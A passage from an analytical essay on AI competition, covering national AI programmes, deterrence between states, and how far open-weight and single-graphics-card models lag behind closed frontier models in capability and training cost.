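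Since then, the companies' planned spending has grown to about three times the $244 billion that Berg and Ho assumed, so money is no longer the main thing a government could add. A government could still make rivals share their chips and researchers, get power stations built faster and guard the results more closely. These powers would help most if AI needs more computing. If it needs an idea nobody has found yet, pooling might even slow the search, because one laboratory would replace several that can try different approaches.

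Berg and Ho also mention obstacles that money would not remove. Engineers have to test a new design on smaller runs before they risk a huge one, and each test takes time. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, might prompt a government to start the programme but could also cut off the supply of chips.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against a US programme to gain a permanent advantage in AI. They thought its supporters wrongly assumed that China would stand by. A data centre that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide, and China could steal the programme's results, sabotage its software or, in the worst case, attack the buildings. They expect each country's ability to wreck the other's project to deter both from trying to dominate, much as nuclear weapons deter a first strike. They call this "mutual assured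 AI malfunction".

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. Everyone would notice a missile attack, but a training run that is about to produce something decisive looks much like one that isn't, so a rival might act too early or too late. Destroying a data centre would also leave the researchers and any copies of the model stored elsewhere. Company data centres are already large enough to be targets, but a government programme would add a declared national aim, which could make a rival more likely to attack. That is a reason to avoid announcing a race, whether companies or the government own the chips.

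### What governments have done

The closest thing to a national programme in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched in November 2025. He ordered the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models, and compared the mission's urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, and in February 2026 it published a list of 26 problems to work on. The mission differs from the project the commission proposed because it uses AI to speed up science and depends on companies for many of its tools.

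Other American measures in 2026 dealt with models that companies had already built. The government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best downloadable model at hacking when it was released, but was well behind the strongest closed American models. The White House set up voluntary reviews of the cyber risks of some closed models. These reviews leave out downloadable models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

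China's government has concentrated on chips and on getting industry to use AI. In 2024 it set up a semiconductor fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in 2025 it published a plan to spread AI through the economy. As in the United States, companies make China's leading models. Their main disadvantage is that they have less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

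Chinese companies have still trained good models on Chinese chips. According to AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, Z.ai used only Huawei chips for GLM-5, an earlier model with 744 billion parameters. Chip shortages limit how much Chinese companies can do at once but have not stopped them from competing.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

Anyone may download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Companies keep the weights of closed models on their own computers and sell access. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it had put the lag at about three months, according to its *Open-weight models*.

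The two versions of the 2026 figure seem inconsistent. Epoch AI also reports that the best score on the index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so an 8-point rise should take about seven months. The mismatch is probably because scores rise in jumps. For example, if the best closed model goes from 150 to 158, and a month later somebody releases an open model that scores 151, the open model is 7 points behind even though closed models passed its score only a month earlier.

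Using another index, Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it in November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures compare public releases, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

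Extending a trend in these lags is risky. In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) drew a line through a similar index and projected that open models would catch up on 3 December, the day of Raschka's comparison. He didn't believe this result. When he repeated the calculation for 18 separate tests, the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout.

The lag also depends on the test used. On Raschka's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses unusual machine-learning problems and counts the same model as the first open one to match GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, a lag of 16 months. Developers have less chance to prepare a model for unfamiliar tests, so the short lags on well-known tests may make open models look closer to the leaders than they are.

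The lag matters most for hacking, because defenders can use that time to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, on 70 short tasks such as finding flaws in software. It did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it on breaking into simulated computer networks. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

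AISI used far fewer networks than short tasks, so it treats the longer lag as weaker evidence. It also warns that its results don't show how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking skill that closed models made in April 2026. By October, Epoch AI put the lag in this field at six to seven months, which gives defenders little time. Epoch AI also reported that GLM-5.3, the next version, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

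### What runs on one graphics card

Most people who download a leading open model can't run it. The files for Kimi K3 are about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, lists 64 or more AI chips for running it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A hobbyist with one graphics card needs a model perhaps a fiftieth of that size.

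Small models have improved quickly too. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models that can run on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6 or 7 months on three measures and 12 months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI thinks the real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

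Sources from 2026 disagree about how far the best single-chip models trail the leaders. In Mozilla's data to 1 September, the best model that runs on a single chip scored 40 on a widely used index, 23 points below the leader. But the investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough for a gaming card, scored 52, one point more than GLM-5.2, a model almost 30 times its size that had come out two months earlier. If GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the closed leaders, the small model was about six months behind them. However, the small model thinks at length before it answers, so it is much slower to use than its score suggests.

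### What it costs to repeat old work

Hobbyists can also follow by training a model from scratch instead of running somebody else's, and the cost of doing so has fallen quickly. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that training GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had cost about $100,000, and in 2024 he trained an equivalent for about $700, as Jaime Sevilla recounted in AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024). Early in 2026 Karpathy reported doing it for about $73, in three hours on one machine with eight chips. By then he had lowered his estimate of the original cost to about $43,000. On either estimate, the cost has halved every eight or nine months.

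A public contest has recorded many of the steps behind savings like these. Entrants train a network the size of the smallest version of GPT-2 until it predicts web text to a fixed standard, and the fastest wins. Every timed run uses the same kind of machine, with eight H100 chips. The starting program took 45 minutes in May 2024. The record was down to about three minutes by early 2025 and has since fallen below two.

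Entrants found better ways to adjust the parameters, used less precise numbers where precision didn't matter and limited how much earlier text the network used. No single idea produced most of the gain. Each record comes with its program, so the next entrant can build on it. At typical rental prices, three minutes on such a machine costs a little over a dollar, which makes thousands of attempts affordable.

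Everyone in this hobbyists' contest has the same target, so it is narrower than open exploration in Stanley and Lehman's sense. But anyone can try any idea, and other people can use the results as stepping stones for their own purposes. In October 2024 the programmer Keller Jordan set a record with Muon, a new method for adjusting parameters. Within a year, Moonshot had used a version of it to train Kimi K2, one of the largest open models, with a trillion parameters.

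### Running a model and building one

Someone who downloads an open-weight model has the finished product and can make as many copies as they like, whereas an amateur rocket builder who had read everything published about the V-2's pump still had to make one that worked.

People who download an open model don't have the means to make the next one. Developers usually keep the training data and methods to themselves. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Users can adapt a downloaded model to a new task, sometimes within hours on one chip, but they couldn't retrain it from scratch.

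Hobbyists could run a model comparable to GPT-4 about nine years before they could expect to train one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. If training costs fall threefold a year, a hobbyist with $1,000 could afford to repeat the training after about ten and a half years, in 2033. But in June 2024 Google released Gemma 2 27B, which fits on a gaming graphics card and scored slightly higher on LMArena than the version of GPT-4 from a year earlier.

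The lag formula multiplies the time that costs take to halve by the number of halvings a follower needs. It fits some cases much better than others. The cost of developing a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), so it halves about every 7.6 months. The price of using such a model falls faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that it drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year on several kinds of test, so it halves every 3.6 to 5.2 months.

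| Follower | Leader's budget ÷ follower's | Lag from the formula | Actual lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, training GPT-2 again for $700 | about 140 | 4.5 years | 5 years |
| A customer who can pay 2% of the early price for GPT-4's ability | 50 | 1.7–2.4 years | about 3 years |
| Moonshot, nearly matching GPT-5 with Kimi K2.5 | about 11, in computing | 2.2 years | under 6 months |
| A hobbyist with a $2,500 card, running a model nearly as good as the leader's | about 800 | 2.9–4.2 years | 6–12 months |

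The formula works well for GPT-2, where Karpathy had to pay for the whole training run himself, but is slightly too optimistic for GPT-4. The price of GPT-4-level ability fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. This was slower than the 5- to 10-fold yearly falls reported in *The Price of Progress*, probably because prices fall at different rates for different tasks.

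For Kimi K2.5, the formula gives a lag more than four times as long as the actual one. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train it, compared with 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, though Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150. Moonshot's next version passed GPT-5 in April.

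Followers catch up partly because they can avoid many of the leader's mistakes. The leader pays for failed experiments as well as successful ones, while a follower can read published methods and hire people who know them. It can also train its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies alleged that Moonshot had done this with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Mozilla described the claim as "asserted, and unshown". Test scores may also overstate how far open models have caught up, since developers can prepare for well-known tests.

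The hobbyist's lag is also short, but because a hobbyist needs to serve only one person and somebody else has paid to train the small model, often with the help of a larger one. The table's ratio of 800 compares a $2,500 card with 64 chips at roughly $30,000 each, but a machine with 64 chips can serve many people at once. At the current rate of price decline, a lag of 6 to 12 months would fit a budget ratio of only 2 to 10.

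The formula assumes that each follower has to pay for the capability again, which is roughly true of rockets and of training a model from scratch. But hobbyists can use a model without training it if a company gives the weights away. Their wait then depends much less on the cost of training than on how soon a company with nearly as much money as the leader catches up, and whether it releases its weights.

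### What could lengthen the lag

A shortage of chips would hurt followers more than leaders if the leaders had ordered theirs first. Stricter American export controls would also hurt Chinese companies, which make most of the best open models. Hobbyists would be affected later, when there were fewer new models to download, though they could keep the ones they already had.

Rising training costs could matter more. The cost of training the largest models grew about 2.4-fold a year until 2024, according to an older Epoch estimate that Longterm Wiki reproduces. If that growth continues and training becomes three times more efficient each year, a follower with a fixed budget, such as a university, will still reach each capability eventually, but its lag will grow by almost ten months every year.

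Companies that raise more money can avoid this. Epoch AI knew of only one model in February 2025 that had been trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but it projected about 30 by the start of 2027. If even a few of their developers publish the weights, hobbyists can stay close behind. The lag would grow if training became so expensive that only two or three companies could afford it and none of them wanted to give the model away.

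Some developers have already become less open. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, but in April 2026 it offered its new model, Muse Spark, only as a service. Alibaba has also offered some of its Qwen models only as a service. A company that has spent billions of dollars on training may prefer to sell access, especially once it no longer needs free releases to attract attention.

Safety is another reason to hold a model back. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August 2026 because the model was good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer might wait much longer before publishing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because it could never withdraw the copies once people had downloaded them. If closed laboratories keep their best models private, outsiders cannot distil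 them and may not know that the capability exists.

The effect of a pause in training depends on who pauses. If only the leaders pause, followers can catch up, and at the current rate the best open models would need four months to do so. If everyone pauses, the lag in months grows while the difference in ability stays the same. If only the open-weight developers pause, the lag would grow most, because the leaders would keep improving while hobbyists had nothing new to download.
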